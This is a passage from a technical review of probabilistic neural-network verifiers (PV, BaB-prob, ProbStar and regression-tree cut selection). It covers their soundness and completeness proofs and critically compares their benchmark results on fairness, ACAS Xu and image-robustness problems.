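ℓ ≤ p ≤ u.

This holds after every round and for every probability in the specification. Interval arithmetic then gives valid bounds on f, so PV's verdict is correct.

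The proof doesn't depend on how PV selects or splits its branches, so a poor heuristic can slow PV down but can't make its verdict wrong. The proof does assume exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

### When PV is certain to finish

Soundness would also hold if ℓ stayed at 0 and u at 1 forever. To show that PV is complete, Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds on each probability converge to its true value. They need five conditions:

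- The bounds on g converge, which means that they close in on a single value as the box shrinks to a point.
- PV eventually cuts every input whose range contains more than one value.
- PV eventually selects every branch with a positive probability.
- The event g = 0 has probability zero.
- The true value of f is not exactly 0.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN both give convergent bounds, although this is less obvious for CROWN because a smaller box can temporarily have a worse bound. For a single neuron ReLU(z) with z between −3 and 2, the usual rule in CROWN uses 0 as the lower line, so the lower bound is 0. If z is between −1 and 2, the rule uses the line z instead, and the lower bound drops to −1.

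Boetius and colleagues solve this problem by comparing CROWN with a cruder method whose bounds always contain CROWN's. The cruder method treats a neuron as off if its input can't be positive, and otherwise passes on the bounds on its input, including negative values. It therefore never widens the bounds at a ReLU. At a linear layer, the width grows by at most a fixed factor, the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in that layer. If L is the product of these factors across the network, then for a box whose sides are at most s, the output bounds are at most L·s apart. CROWN's bounds are at least as close together, so they also converge as s approaches zero.

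For the two-input network, both linear layers have a factor of 2, so L = 4. If a box with sides of length s is still open, the lower bound on f is below 0 and the upper bound is at least 0. Every value of f on the box lies between these bounds, so it is at most 4s away from 0. An input with f = 0.1 therefore can't be in an open box once the sides are shorter than 0.025.

The same argument works for any network with such a constant. When all open boxes have sides of at most s, the gap between the bounds on p satisfies

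u − ℓ ≤ P(|g| ≤ L·s).

As s approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches P(g = 0), which is zero by assumption, so the gap closes. When inputs have unlimited ranges, some branches always remain infinite, so the argument also needs the fact that their total probability approaches zero. Discrete inputs are easier, since finitely many cuts reduce them to single values.

The argument requires PV to keep working on all parts of the input space, and SelectProb ensures this. Suppose a branch with probability q is waiting to be selected. Because branches do not overlap, at most 1/q of them can have probability q or more. PV selects these first and either settles them or splits them into smaller branches. Eventually all the other branches have probability below q, and PV selects the waiting branch.

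Once the bounds on every pᵢ converge, so do the bounds on f. If f is positive, its lower bound eventually becomes positive, and PV proves the specification. If f is negative, its upper bound eventually becomes negative, and PV refutes it.

The condition on g = 0 rules out cases such as g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x uniform between 0 and 1. This function is always 0, so the event g ≥ 0 has probability 1. But on an interval of width w, interval arithmetic gives bounds of −w and w, so the lower bound is always below 0. However long PV runs with these bounds, it can only show that the probability is between 0 and 1.

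Boetius and colleagues consider the condition mild because a user can require g ≥ ε instead, for a suitable small ε > 0. But in the example, this changes the probability from 1 to 0. A proof that P(g ≥ ε) is at least 95% also proves this for P(g ≥ 0), so the change is harmless when g ≥ 0 describes safe behaviour. If g ≥ 0 describes unsafe behaviour, the change could exclude some unsafe inputs, so the user should require g ≥ −ε instead. The issue should rarely arise in a trained network, because its weights would have to cancel exactly over a whole region.

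PV can also succeed when the condition fails, as in the parity encoding. After a cut on xₐ, the bounds on −xₐ for disadvantaged applicants are both exactly 0, which is enough for PV to count the branch towards the event.

### The fastest heuristic and the missing guarantee

LongestEdge meets the requirement that PV eventually cuts every input, but BaBSB does not. The following invented function shows how BaBSB can get stuck:

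g(x₁, x₂) = 0.01·x₁ + t(x₂),

where both inputs are between 0 and 1 and t swings several times between −1 and 1. Suppose that the interval bounds on t are −1 and 1 for the whole range of x₂ and also for each half. Cutting x₂ then appears to achieve nothing. Cutting x₁ raises the lower bound on one half very slightly, so BaBSB cuts x₁, and it makes the same choice in every later round. The branches become thinner and thinner strips, each covering the full range of x₂. Since g takes positive and negative values on every strip, PV never settles any of them.

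The implementation by Boetius and colleagues makes a stuck search less likely by rounding BaBSB's bounds to four decimal places and choosing at random between cuts with equal scores. In the example, the scores would usually be equal once the strips were narrower than about 0.01, and PV would begin to cut x₂ as well. The completeness proof does not cover the rounding and random choice.

BaBSB-LongestEdge-k restores the guarantee by using LongestEdge for every k-th cut along each path down the search tree and BaBSB for the rest. With k = 10, BaBSB could cut x₁ nine times in the example, which would reduce its range to 1/512. The tenth cut would then have to be on x₂, because its range would still be 1.

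The guarantee holds for any number of inputs. If a box has n continuous inputs with bounded ranges, n LongestEdge cuts are enough to halve its widest range, and the BaBSB cuts in between can't widen any range. All the ranges therefore shrink towards zero, as the proof requires. In the comparison by Boetius and colleagues, the version with k = 10 also solved all 18 fairness problems, but took slightly longer on each than plain BaBSB.

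## What the input-splitting verifier proved, and how fast

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on four sets of problems: FairSquare's income classifiers, the violation rates of the ACAS Xu networks, small changes to the inputs of one ACAS Xu network, and a new fairness benchmark called MiniACSIncome. They ran everything on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor from 2013 and no GPU. PV used BaBSB to choose its cuts and CROWN to bound the network's output. The January 2025 version of the paper gives the detailed results. According to the abstract of the ICML version, PV cut solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds on various existing benchmarks.

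They reran two of the older tools, FairSquare and ε-ProVe, on the same desktop. For SpaceScanner, whose code is not public, and ProVe_SLR, which needs many hours, they used the developers' published times. Those times came from better hardware, which puts PV at a disadvantage in the comparison. Converse and colleagues ran SpaceScanner on a 2017 server processor with up to 46 threads, and Marzari and colleagues ran ProVe_SLR on a 2022 processor with a modern GPU.

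### FairSquare's income classifiers

The benchmark is the three neural networks, each with one or two hidden neurons, from FairSquare's 2017 salary tests. The two smaller networks use age and years of education, and the third also uses capital gains. A network again counts as fair if the ratio between women and men is at least 85%.

The benchmark applies this test to the whole population and then only to people aged 18 or over, whom it treats as "qualified". It uses three input distributions: one with independent attributes, a Bayesian network that links the attributes, and the same Bayesian network with years of education capped at the person's age. These two definitions, three distributions and three neural networks make 18 problems, each with a 15-minute time limit.

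PV solved all 18 and found the networks fair every time. FairSquare solved 14. The table compares the two tools on those 14 problems:

| Time | PV | FairSquare |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 s | 44 s |
| Mean | 5 s | 109 s |
| Longest | 17 s | 657 s |

PV's advantage over FairSquare was largest for the three-input network. With independent attributes, PV took one or two seconds, while FairSquare took 451 seconds under one definition of fairness and 657 under the other. With linked attributes, PV took between 4 and 56 seconds, and FairSquare timed out in all four cases. For the smallest network, both tools finished in two or three seconds when the attributes were independent.

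Rerunning FairSquare made the comparison much fairer, because using its published times would have exaggerated PV's lead several times over. In 2017, Albarghouthi and colleagues reported search times of 456 and 237 seconds for the two smaller networks under a population model with linked attributes. On the desktop, FairSquare needed 33 to 76 seconds for these networks under the same definition of fairness. The comparisons with SpaceScanner and ProVe_SLR could also exaggerate PV's lead, although those tools ran on better hardware, which makes this less likely.

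Much of PV's advantage comes from tight bounds. When Boetius and colleagues replaced CROWN with interval arithmetic, PV was slower on every problem and solved only 14 of the 18, the same number as FairSquare.

The benchmark's distributions have no lower limits, so the population includes people with negative ages, and this flaw affects the verdicts. Boetius and colleagues repeated the tests with distributions restricted to realistic values, which FairSquare does not support. With these distributions, PV proved fairness in 14 problems and unfairness in three, and ran out of time on one.

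All four changed results are for the three-input network with linked attributes. In one case, PV took 4 seconds to prove that the network satisfied demographic parity in the original population, which could not exist, and 2 seconds to prove that it violated demographic parity in the realistic one. Both proofs are correct because they are about different populations.

The unsolved problem uses the capped education and considers only qualified people. PV solved the original version in 56 seconds, but it could not solve the realistic one in 15 minutes with any of the three splitting rules, even though the network has only two hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues found that the bounds on the problem's probabilities converged very slowly. They suspect that the boundary between the network's two decisions is intricate in a region that has much more probability once the unrealistic people are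 excluded.

### Violation rates of ACAS Xu networks

The second experiment measured how often ACAS Xu networks violate property φ₂, the rule about distant and slow intruders, when inputs are uniformly distributed. The table shows the three networks for which Marzari and colleagues had published exact rates. Boetius and colleagues recorded PV's bounds after ten seconds, a minute and an hour.

| Network | PV, 10 s | PV, 1 min | PV, 1 h | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe, 99.9% confidence |
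|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | at most 3.61% in 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | at most 0.73% in 20 s |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min | at most 4.52% in 57 s |

All three of ProVe_SLR's rates lie within PV's bounds. The tools were written separately, so this agreement is some evidence that neither has a serious programming error.

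How useful the bounds are depends on the question. A minute is enough to prove a limit of 2% for N4,9, while PV needed up to an hour to prove the same limit for N4,3. N5,8 exceeds 2%, but an hour is not enough to prove that it does, because the lower bound has only reached 1.97% by then.

PV gives a rough answer quickly, but its progress then slows. Between one minute and one hour, the gap between the bounds for N4,3 shrank from 1.65 to 0.62 percentage points, a factor of 2.7 for sixty times the running time. The factor for N5,8 was 2.6.

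This is about what would be expected from the geometry of boxes. With five inputs, halving the sides of the boxes along the boundary takes about 16 times as many boxes, so the gap should shrink by the fourth root of the increase in computing time. For a 60-fold increase, that is a factor of 2.8. The gap for N4,9 shrank more, by a factor of about 7.

If PV continued on N4,3 at the predicted pace, the gap would still be about 0.36 percentage points after the 8 hours and 46 minutes that ProVe_SLR took. The experiment therefore shows that PV reaches a useful range much sooner, but not that it would reach ProVe_SLR's precision sooner. However, ProVe_SLR had a GPU, and PV would also run faster with one.

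Two other ACAS Xu properties were much harder. For property φ₇ on network N1,9, after ten seconds PV could show only that the violation rate was at most 98.71%. After an hour the upper bound was 30.45% and the lower bound was still 0. For property φ₈ on N2,9, the bounds after an hour were 0 and 15.23%.

### The comparison with ε-ProVe

For N4,3 and N5,8, PV's guaranteed upper bounds after ten seconds were lower than the upper bounds ε-ProVe produced in about a minute, even though ε-ProVe should be faster because it does not have to provide certainty.

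These two networks were not typical of the 36 to which φ₂ applies. Boetius and colleagues ran both tools on all 36, allowing PV up to a minute. PV found the tighter upper bound on 16 networks and was also faster on 13 of those. ε-ProVe found the tighter bound on the other 20. Its advantage was clearest on networks with few or no violations. On four networks, it reported an upper bound of 0.00% after one second, while PV's upper bounds after a minute were between 0.54% and 1.37%.

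The paper's two sets of ε-ProVe results do not match. ε-ProVe's bound for N4,3 is 3.61% after 65 seconds in one set, but 2.43% after 41 seconds in the larger comparison. PV's bound is still worse than 2.43% after ten seconds, and PV takes between 30 seconds and a minute to beat it. The larger comparison also gives tighter ε-ProVe bounds for N4,9 and N5,8. Some variation is normal because ε-ProVe uses random samples, but the paper does not explain such large differences.

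The larger comparison also seems to make ε-ProVe's upper bounds look tighter than they are. At the setting Marzari and colleagues used in their own experiments, up to 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box may be unsafe, and an upper bound of 0.00% cannot include this allowance. If Boetius and colleagues used the same setting, a correct upper bound would be up to half a percentage point higher. With this correction, PV would have the tighter bound after a minute on 27 of the 36 networks instead of 16.

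If 99.9% confidence is enough, plain sampling beats both tools. On N4,3, a half-second test by Marzari and colleagues gave a narrower range than PV's bounds after an hour.

### Small changes to ACAS Xu inputs

The third experiment repeated the robustness study of Converse and colleagues, who had used SpaceScanner to measure how often small changes to an input alter the advice of ACAS Xu network N1,1. Boetius and colleagues chose 25 reference inputs, five for each of the network's possible answers. In each input, they let the distance and direction to the intruder vary uniformly by up to 5% of their full range either way and kept the other three values fixed. PV bounded the probability of each of the five answers for every reference input, giving 125 problems. It stopped when the bounds were at most 0.1 percentage points apart.

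PV's median time was 6 seconds and its maximum was 209 seconds. Its average was 21 seconds, whereas Converse and colleagues had reported an average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, about 94 times as long.

This factor is only approximate, because the two tools solved different problems. ACAS Xu's training data is not public, so Boetius and colleagues drew their reference inputs at random. PV's times varied widely between inputs, and a different selection could have changed the average considerably. Still, even PV's slowest problem took about a tenth of SpaceScanner's average time, although PV ran on a weaker processor.

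The problems also suited input splitting because only two inputs vary. The boundaries between answers are therefore curves in a plane, and halving the gap takes about twice as many boxes, compared with 16 times as many for five inputs. This explains how PV reached a precision of 0.1 percentage points in seconds here, whereas an hour was not enough for φ₂.

Boetius and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about the network than Converse and colleagues had. In PV's results, "clear of conflict" was the most common answer around every reference input, even the 20 at which the network advises a turn. Around these 20, it made up between 62% and 97% of the answers. Boetius and colleagues do not claim that their conclusion is right, since both studies cover only 25 small regions. Each bound applies to only one region, so together they provide little evidence about the network as a whole.

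### MiniACSIncome

The FairSquare benchmark was too easy to reveal PV's limits, so Boetius and colleagues created a harder one, MiniACSIncome. It uses 2018 US census data on about 100,000 working people. As in the older benchmark, a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to prove or refute demographic parity between women and men.

The first of the eight versions uses only the person's sex, and each later version adds one attribute, in this order: type of employer, education, weekly working hours, marital status, race, relationship and age. The distribution comes from the Bayesian network that Boetius and colleagues fitted to the census data. Each version has its own neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The time limit is an hour.

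| Attributes | Network inputs | Possible people | PV's time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 s | unfair |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 41 s | unfair |
| 3 | 34 | 382 | 121 s | unfair |
| 4 | 35 | 38,000 | 219 s | unfair |
| 5 | 40 | 190,000 | 367 s | unfair |
| 6 | 49 | 1.7 million | 675 s | unfair |
| 7 | 67 | 31 million | 1,314 s | unfair |
| 8 | 68 | 2.4 billion | over 1 h | undecided |

The networks have more inputs than there are attributes because of the one-hot form. "Possible people" means the number of different combinations of attributes.

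Since this number is finite, a simple program can solve the problem by running the network on every combination and adding up the probabilities. Boetius and colleagues used such a program as a baseline. It was faster than PV for up to three attributes, when all the combinations fit into one batch, but slower with more. From four to seven attributes, the number of combinations grew about 800-fold, while PV's time grew only sixfold. PV can settle many combinations at once when the network makes the same decision throughout a box.

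PV's lead over this baseline depends on the hardware. Marzari and colleagues ran an ACAS Xu network on about two million inputs per second. At that speed, checking all 2.4 billion combinations in the largest version would take 20 minutes, plus the time to compute their probabilities. Brute force on a faster computer might therefore solve the one problem that PV could not solve in an hour on the old desktop, but PV would also run faster on that computer.

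Some of the seven verdicts are unsurprising. The first network takes only the person's sex as input, and its test results show that it predicts a high income for every man and no woman. The second also predicted a high income for no woman in the test data. The later networks are more accurate and less extreme, but PV still refuted parity for each.

### Why larger networks took no longer

Boetius and colleagues also trained 19 larger networks for the version with four attributes. Ten had a single hidden layer with 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, and nine had two to ten layers of ten neurons each. PV reached a verdict on all of them, and its running time hardly depended on their size.

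This was unexpected, but network size affects PV only indirectly. A larger network makes each bound slower to compute, but the number of boxes depends on the shape of the boundary between the two decisions. All 20 networks, including the original with ten neurons, predicted income with 74% or 75% accuracy. Four attributes probably contain too little information for the extra neurons to be useful, so the larger networks may have learned boundaries no more complicated than the original's.

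The benchmark also limits how much work a complicated boundary can cause. Every cut divides a finite set of people, so a search over 38,000 combinations needs at most about 76,000 branches. Continuous inputs have no such limit. Boetius and colleagues therefore do not conclude that PV can handle large networks in general, and they call for tests on data where larger networks perform better. Their results support this caution, because PV handled a network with 10,000 neurons but ran out of time on FairSquare's realistic problem with a network of two neurons.

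PV proved only two networks in MiniACSIncome fair, both among the larger ones, with 2,000 and 3,000 neurons. Their precision and recall on the test data imply that the first predicts a high income for about 28% of women and 47% of men, a ratio of about 0.6. For the second, the ratio is between 0.6 and 0.7. The paper does not give a separate threshold for MiniACSIncome. If the paper used the usual 0.8, both networks would fail demographic parity on the test data. This would not contradict PV's proofs, which concern the population described by the Bayesian network, but that population would then differ from the test data enough to change the verdict.

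### Independent evidence

All these measurements of PV come from its developers. Their code and benchmarks are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. The comparison with FairSquare is the clearest, because both tools solved identical problems on one computer. PV's advantages over SpaceScanner and ProVe_SLR are large, but those comparisons used different machines, and the one with SpaceScanner also used different inputs.

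None of the four experiments has more than eight attributes, and the ACAS Xu networks have only 300 hidden neurons. Wang and Tsiotras report that BaB-prob, which splits neurons instead of inputs, outperforms earlier verifiers on problems with more inputs.

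## Splitting neurons and guiding the cuts, 2025 and 2026

The probability of a box is easy to compute, but approximating a slanted boundary requires more boxes as the number of inputs grows. Halving the sides of the boxes along the boundary multiplies their number by about 16 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, by 256 for nine inputs, and by more than 500 million for 30. Splitting neurons avoids this growth, but the branches are then polytopes, whose probabilities are much harder to compute.

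BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras's verifier, splits neurons and estimates the probabilities of the polytopes. Li and colleagues' method keeps the boxes but chooses the cuts more carefully.

### ProbStar and the probability of a polytope

In 2023, a group led by Hoang-Dung Tran introduced the ProbStar ("probabilistic star") for networks with Gaussian inputs. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it by a centre c, a matrix V, a list of linear conditions Cα ≤ d and a normal distribution for α. It contains the points

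x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d,

and its probability is P(Cα ≤ d).

A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV. At an unstable ReLU neuron, the ProbStar splits into an "on" copy and an "off" copy, each with one more condition. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, splitting both neurons gives SpaceScanner's four triangles.

Each condition is a linear inequality in Gaussian variables. For a single condition, the formula Φ(m/s) from PROVEN gives the exact probability. If there are two conditions and each holds with probability ½, the probability that both hold is

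1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

where ρ is the correlation between the two expressions. This is 1/4 for ρ = 0 and 1/3 for ρ = 0.5. Larger sets of conditions usually have no such formula, so a computer has to approximate an integral with one dimension for each condition. The number of inputs matters less. Ten conditions on an image with 3,072 colour values still give a ten-dimensional integral. But a branch deep in the search can have hundreds of conditions.

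*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a tool that offers an exact and an approximate version of the method. The exact version follows every possible combination of neuron states, which takes a lot of computation. The approximate version drops any ProbStar whose probability falls below a user-set threshold. The dropped inputs could be safe or unsafe, so the final probability is known only to within a range.

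The tool can also follow a system over time, such as a neural network that controls a car's distance from the car ahead. Tran reports the probability that the car gets too close at some point and stays too close for five more steps. The range is 1.90% to 1.91% for the first 20 steps, but 1.21% to 1.25% for the first 30. The probability can't fall over a longer period, because any event that begins in the first 20 steps also begins in the first 30. Unless the settings differed, at least one of these ranges must be wrong.

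### How BaB-prob bounds a branch

BaB-prob decides whether P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η for a network with a single output f, a random input X and a threshold η. The exact version of ProbStar works through every combination of neuron states, but BaB-prob can stop much earlier because it also has bounds for unfinished branches.

A branch is a set of conditions on neurons, each of which says that a neuron's input z is at least 0 ("on") or below 0 ("off"). For each branch, BaB-prob bounds the probability that an input belongs to the branch and also satisfies f > 0. CROWN provides linear functions f_L ≤ f ≤ f_U for the output and z_L ≤ z ≤ z_U for each neuron. The lower bound on the branch's probability is the probability that

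- f_L(X) > 0,
- z_L(X) ≥ 0 for every neuron that the branch requires to be on, and
- z_U(X) < 0 for every neuron that it requires to be off.

For the upper bound, BaB-prob swaps the lower and upper functions. Both bounds are therefore probabilities of polytopes.

The proof that these bounds are valid proceeds layer by layer, because the linear functions for a deep neuron only hold for inputs that meet the branch's conditions in earlier layers. First-layer neurons are linear functions of the input, so there is no error there, and an input that meets the three requirements above also meets the true conditions in the first layer. The linear functions for the second layer are then valid at that input, and so on up to the output.

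The search then works as follows:

1. Add up the lower bounds of all branches, and add up their upper bounds.
2. If the total lower bound is at least η, report "true". If the total upper bound is below η, report "false".
3. Otherwise, take the branch with the largest gap between its bounds and split it on an unstable neuron.
4. Bound the two new branches and return to step 1.

PV's selection rule is a special case of step 3. An unsettled box in PV has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to its probability, so the most probable box also has the largest gap.

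On the two-input network with uniform inputs, BaB-prob needs only three splits to find the exact probability of a safe output. The table assumes that CROWN's lower lines have slope 1.

| Splits | Branches | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

The first split is on the neuron with input x₁ + x₂ − 1. If this neuron is off, CROWN gives (x₂ − x₁)/2 ≤ f ≤ 0.5 − x₁ + x₂. Within this half of the square, the lower bound is positive on an area of 0.25 and the upper bound on an area of 0.4375. If the neuron is on, the areas are 0.083 and 0.281. The gap between the two areas is slightly larger in the "on" branch, so BaB-prob splits that branch next.

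After the third split, the four branches have safe areas of 1/4, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which add up to 11/16, or 0.6875. BaB-prob often does not need the exact value. After two splits, it can already prove a threshold of 0.5 and refute one of 0.7.

The search always ends because the number of neurons is finite. Once a branch has no unstable neurons, f is linear on it and its two bounds are equal. Once this holds for every branch, the total bounds are equal too, and step 2 must give an answer. BaB-prob can therefore also decide ties, such as a true probability of exactly η, which PV's completeness proof has to exclude. This assumes exact polytope probabilities. The search may need up to 2ᵏ branches for k unstable neurons.

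### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting a deep neuron too early can be unhelpful. Suppose the two-input network had another layer with a ReLU neuron that takes f as input. Before any splits, CROWN's bounds are −x₁ ≤ f ≤ 1.5 − 2x₁. For any x₁ between 0 and 0.75, these bounds don't determine whether the new neuron is on or off. If BaB-prob split this neuron first, such inputs could belong to either branch, so they could count towards both upper bounds but neither lower bound.

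Wang and Tsiotras measure this problem with a neuron's uncertainty level,

q = P(z_U(X) ≥ 0 and z_L(X) < 0),

which is 0.75 for the new neuron. After splits on both first-layer neurons, f is linear on each branch and the uncertainty level is 0.

They propose two ways of choosing which neuron to split. BaB-prob-ordered always splits an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one, so the uncertainty level is always 0. But a low uncertainty level doesn't make a split useful, because the neuron may hardly affect the output. This is a particular problem for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer.

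BaB+BaBSR-prob therefore starts from BaBSR, a score that Bunel and colleagues developed for worst-case verification. The score estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on f. The verifier goes through the neurons from the highest score to the lowest and splits the first one whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. This took up to a hundred times fewer splits than the ordered version on convolutional networks, but generally took more on fully connected networks.

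### Results on images and low-dimensional problems

In the main tests, the verifier had to decide whether a correctly classified image, once random noise was added, had at least a 95% chance of still scoring higher for the correct class than for one randomly chosen other class. Wang and Tsiotras used 30 images for each network, a 120-second time limit and a modern GPU. They also took problems from VNN-COMP 2025 and replaced each region of inputs with Gaussian noise of a matching size. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved, with the VNN-COMP problems in the last five rows.

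| Problems | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers (Conv-16-4) | 3,072 | 16.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
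| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |

BaB-prob did much better than PV on most problems with many inputs, and PV did much better on ACAS Xu. But the number of inputs is not the only factor. Both versions of BaB-prob solved all the cersyve problems, whose networks have at most five inputs, and PV did not.

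PV also did worse than PROVEN on several image networks, although PROVEN makes no splits. PV can count a box only if CROWN's bound is positive everywhere in it, even at corners that random noise almost never reaches. PROVEN instead measures how often the bound is positive. BaB-prob does the same, so its lead over PV comes partly from measuring linear bounds this way and partly from splitting neurons. The comparison with PROVEN isolates the effect of splitting more clearly. On Conv-16-4, splitting raised the success rate from 16.7% to 70%.

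The tests may have put PV at a disadvantage because it can bound many boxes in parallel, but both verifiers handled only four branches at a time on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and usually eight on the VNN-COMP problems. The semidefinite programming method of Fazlyab and colleagues ran out of memory or time on all the larger problems it could accept.

The noise in the image tests was also very small. For CIFAR-10, 99.7% of the noise lies within a ball of radius 0.01. If this is a Euclidean distance and colour values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for each value is about 0.00017, less than a twentieth of the step between neighbouring levels in a normal image file. The results therefore compare how well the verifiers can prove robustness, but they don't show that the networks can cope with visible noise.

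### The role of sampling in the reported verdicts

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound if the bounds on each polytope's probability are valid. In their experiments, they estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples because exact computation can be slow. The reported verdicts therefore hold only with a stated confidence.

They compute the confidence with Bernstein's inequality, which is often sharper than Hoeffding's because it takes the variance into account. If the estimated lower bound exceeds the threshold by a margin m, the chance that the true lower bound is below the threshold is at most

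exp( −N·m² / (2V + 2m/3) ).

Here N is the number of samples for each probability, and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branches, where p is a branch's lower bound. With a single branch and an estimate of 95.3%, the chance of error is about 0.005%. If the same probability is spread over hundreds of small branches, V is much larger, and keeping the chance of error below 0.01% can require a margin of about 1.3 percentage points.

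More than 99.5% of the solved problems had a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴, but problems below that level also counted as solved. The formula covers only a single check whose timing is fixed in advance, while BaB-prob can check after every split. VeriFair's adaptive inequality addresses this problem. Correcting for 10,000 checks would require margins only about 1.4 times as large.

The proofs also cover noise that stays inside the 99.7% region. A 95% probability for this noise guarantees only 0.997 × 0.95, or about 94.7%, for the full Gaussian distribution.

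At this level of confidence, it would be simpler to sample the network directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100,000 runs on noisy images would estimate the probability to within 0.7 percentage points with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁴. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to obtain the reference answers for 60 small test networks, and both versions of BaB-prob agreed with all of them. In its tested form, BaB-prob therefore gives no stronger guarantee than ordinary sampling. Its practical value depends on whether someone can replace the estimates with guaranteed bounds using a reasonable amount of computation.

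Simple guaranteed bounds are too weak for this purpose. For example, the probability that several conditions all hold is at least 1 minus the sum of their chances of failing. Each branch of the two-input network has two conditions that each fail half the time, so the bound is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Still, sampling affects only one step of BaB-prob, and the method's linear bounds on the network are certain. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses samples to tighten the linear bounds themselves, so better integration would not make its results certain.

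### Placing cuts near the safety boundary

Li and colleagues, who presented their method at the UAI conference in August 2026, use boxes instead of polytopes. The sides of the boxes follow the axes of the inputs' Gaussian distribution, so the probability of each box is a simple product even if the inputs are correlated.

PV's midpoint cuts may be far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. In the two-input network, a cut at x₁ = 0.75 leaves the unsafe strip to its right undecided because CROWN's upper bound there is exactly 0. A cut at 0.76 lowers this bound to −0.02, so CROWN can immediately prove that an area of 0.24 is unsafe. PV would need several more cuts, at 0.875, 0.8125 and so on, to prove about as much area unsafe.

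The method of Li and colleagues uses samples to find such cuts:

1. Select the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random inputs from the box.
3. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, draw more inputs and mostly keep those whose outputs are close to the safety limit.
4. Fit a regression tree to these samples. The tree cuts the box along one input at a time, at points where the outputs on each side vary as little as possible. A penalty discourages very thin boxes.
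5. Use CROWN to check whether each resulting box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and keep the others as undecided.

A tree of depth five produces up to 32 boxes. As in PV, poor cuts can't make a verdict wrong, because only CROWN's bounds can determine a box's verdict.

Gaussian inputs can take any value, so the search starts with a large box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. Inputs outside the box count as undecided, which widens the computed probability range by less than 0.001 percentage points but keeps it sound.

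In theory, the search continues until the undecided boxes have a total probability below a limit ε. The experiments used a looser rule and stopped once every undecided box had a probability of at most ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, 5,000 such boxes could leave a gap of 5 percentage points.

Li and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to ten times over a basic branch and bound that always halves a box along its longest side. That rule did much worse than BaBSB in the tests by Boetius and colleagues. Li and colleagues don't claim this speed-up over ProbStar.

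The clearest test of the claim used nine networks that imitate ACAS Xu networks but have the smooth tanh activation function. The baseline finished on only two within 30 minutes, taking 1,413 and 1,020 seconds. The new method took 68 and 60 seconds on those two, making it 21 and 17 times as fast, well above the claimed ten. On the other seven, it finished in 2 to 22 minutes and found narrower ranges than the baseline had after 30 minutes.

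On nine of the original ACAS Xu networks, the baseline did not finish within two hours. Branch and bound has valid bounds at every step, but the paper gives none for these runs. The new method found narrower ranges than ProbStar on all nine networks. Its ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, compared with 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar. It was also 1.1 to 6.8 times as fast, although it used a GPU and ProbStar did not.

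The largest speed-up was on network N1,6, which Li and colleagues had also used to tune their method. They tried 250 combinations of settings on it and used the best one for all the ACAS Xu tests.

A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs is a harder test. Its safety properties require it to correct a tilt to the right or left.

| Network and tilt | Gap, regression trees | Gap, ProbStar | Time, regression trees | Time, ProbStar |
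|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, right | 65.2 points | 71.5 points | 34 s | 141 s |
| Network 0, left | 26.5 points | 83.2 points | 24 s | 225 s |
| Network 1, right | 23.1 points | 55.4 points | 19 s | 225 s |
| Network 1, left | 7.9 points | 35.7 points | 13 s | 117 s |

The new method was again faster and more precise, but most of these ranges are too wide to be useful. Both methods ignored pieces with a probability below 0.1%, so more computing time could narrow the ranges. Li and colleagues did not run the basic baseline on these networks because they expected it to produce too many boxes.

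Well-placed cuts reduce the number of boxes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also report that CROWN takes up much of the running time, and that some boxes need many cuts even though the boundary touches only a small part of them. The method works with any activation function that CROWN can handle, whereas ProbStar needs piecewise linear functions such as ReLU.

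Their tests don't include BaB-prob or any network with more than nine inputs. For networks with few inputs, the results support using samples to choose cuts but don't show whether this is better than BaBSB. For images, neuron splitting has much better evidence.

### Probabilities over a language model's responses

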